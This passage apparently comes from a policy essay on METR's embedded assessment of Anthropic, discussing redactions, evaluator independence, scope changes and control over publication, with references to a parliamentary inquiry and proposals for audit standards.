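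This is a plausible reason, since a rival could learn from such details which methods work. But Anthropic alone decided what met that description. METR could share its main conclusions freely and had the right to say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but can't judge whether METR interpreted it correctly.

Readers now have to trust both Anthropic and METR. If a reader assigns a probability of 0.9 each to Anthropic's data being sound and to METR having judged them well, the probability that both are true is at least 0.8. Without METR, the reader would have had only Anthropic's public statement.

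In November, a committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic about the redactions. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) replied for the company on 4 December that it could not give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information. White accepts that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors publish a redacted version and give the full one to company boards and, in some cases, regulators. Anthropic's refusal suggests that developers will not always voluntarily give legislators the full version.

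Six weeks before METR's assessment appeared, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* for a higher standard, under which outsiders may have to trust that evaluators are not lying but should not have to trust their scientific judgement. Publishing the evidence would also show which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly to the company. METR's assessment does not meet that standard because of the redactions.

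Evaluators can reduce their reliance on a company's statements by comparing the full and public versions of its report. Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR said at the time that its practices would not be robust against a developer that tried to game the review.

### Who pays, sets the scope and approves publication

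METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, so it avoided the usual conflict of interest, where the audited company pays the auditor. But it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis, and still needs the company's permission to do its work. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. A team that works in the company's offices, using its equipment and internal tools, is hard to describe as operationally independent, even if nobody interferes with the team's conclusions.

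Personal ties are another concern. During the assessment, one member of METR's team discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. Brundage and colleagues would go further and require a cooling-off period before people move between AI companies and audit roles.

Anthropic also influenced the scope. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. A developer that can withdraw part of an audit can prevent the auditor from reaching an unwelcome finding.

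Control over publication has varied. For Mythos 5.1, METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. For the team that started in October, 春夏冬 reports that Anthropic cannot veto publication of the risk analysis. Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. A general right to edit could easily allow such influence.

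Gyges (2026) answers "No" in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, citing METR's small staff, its social ties to employees of AI companies and Anthropic's power to revoke its access. METR has since published a finding that Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration, so its social ties did not stop it from criticising the company. The objection about revocable access is harder to answer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot revoke its supervisors' access.
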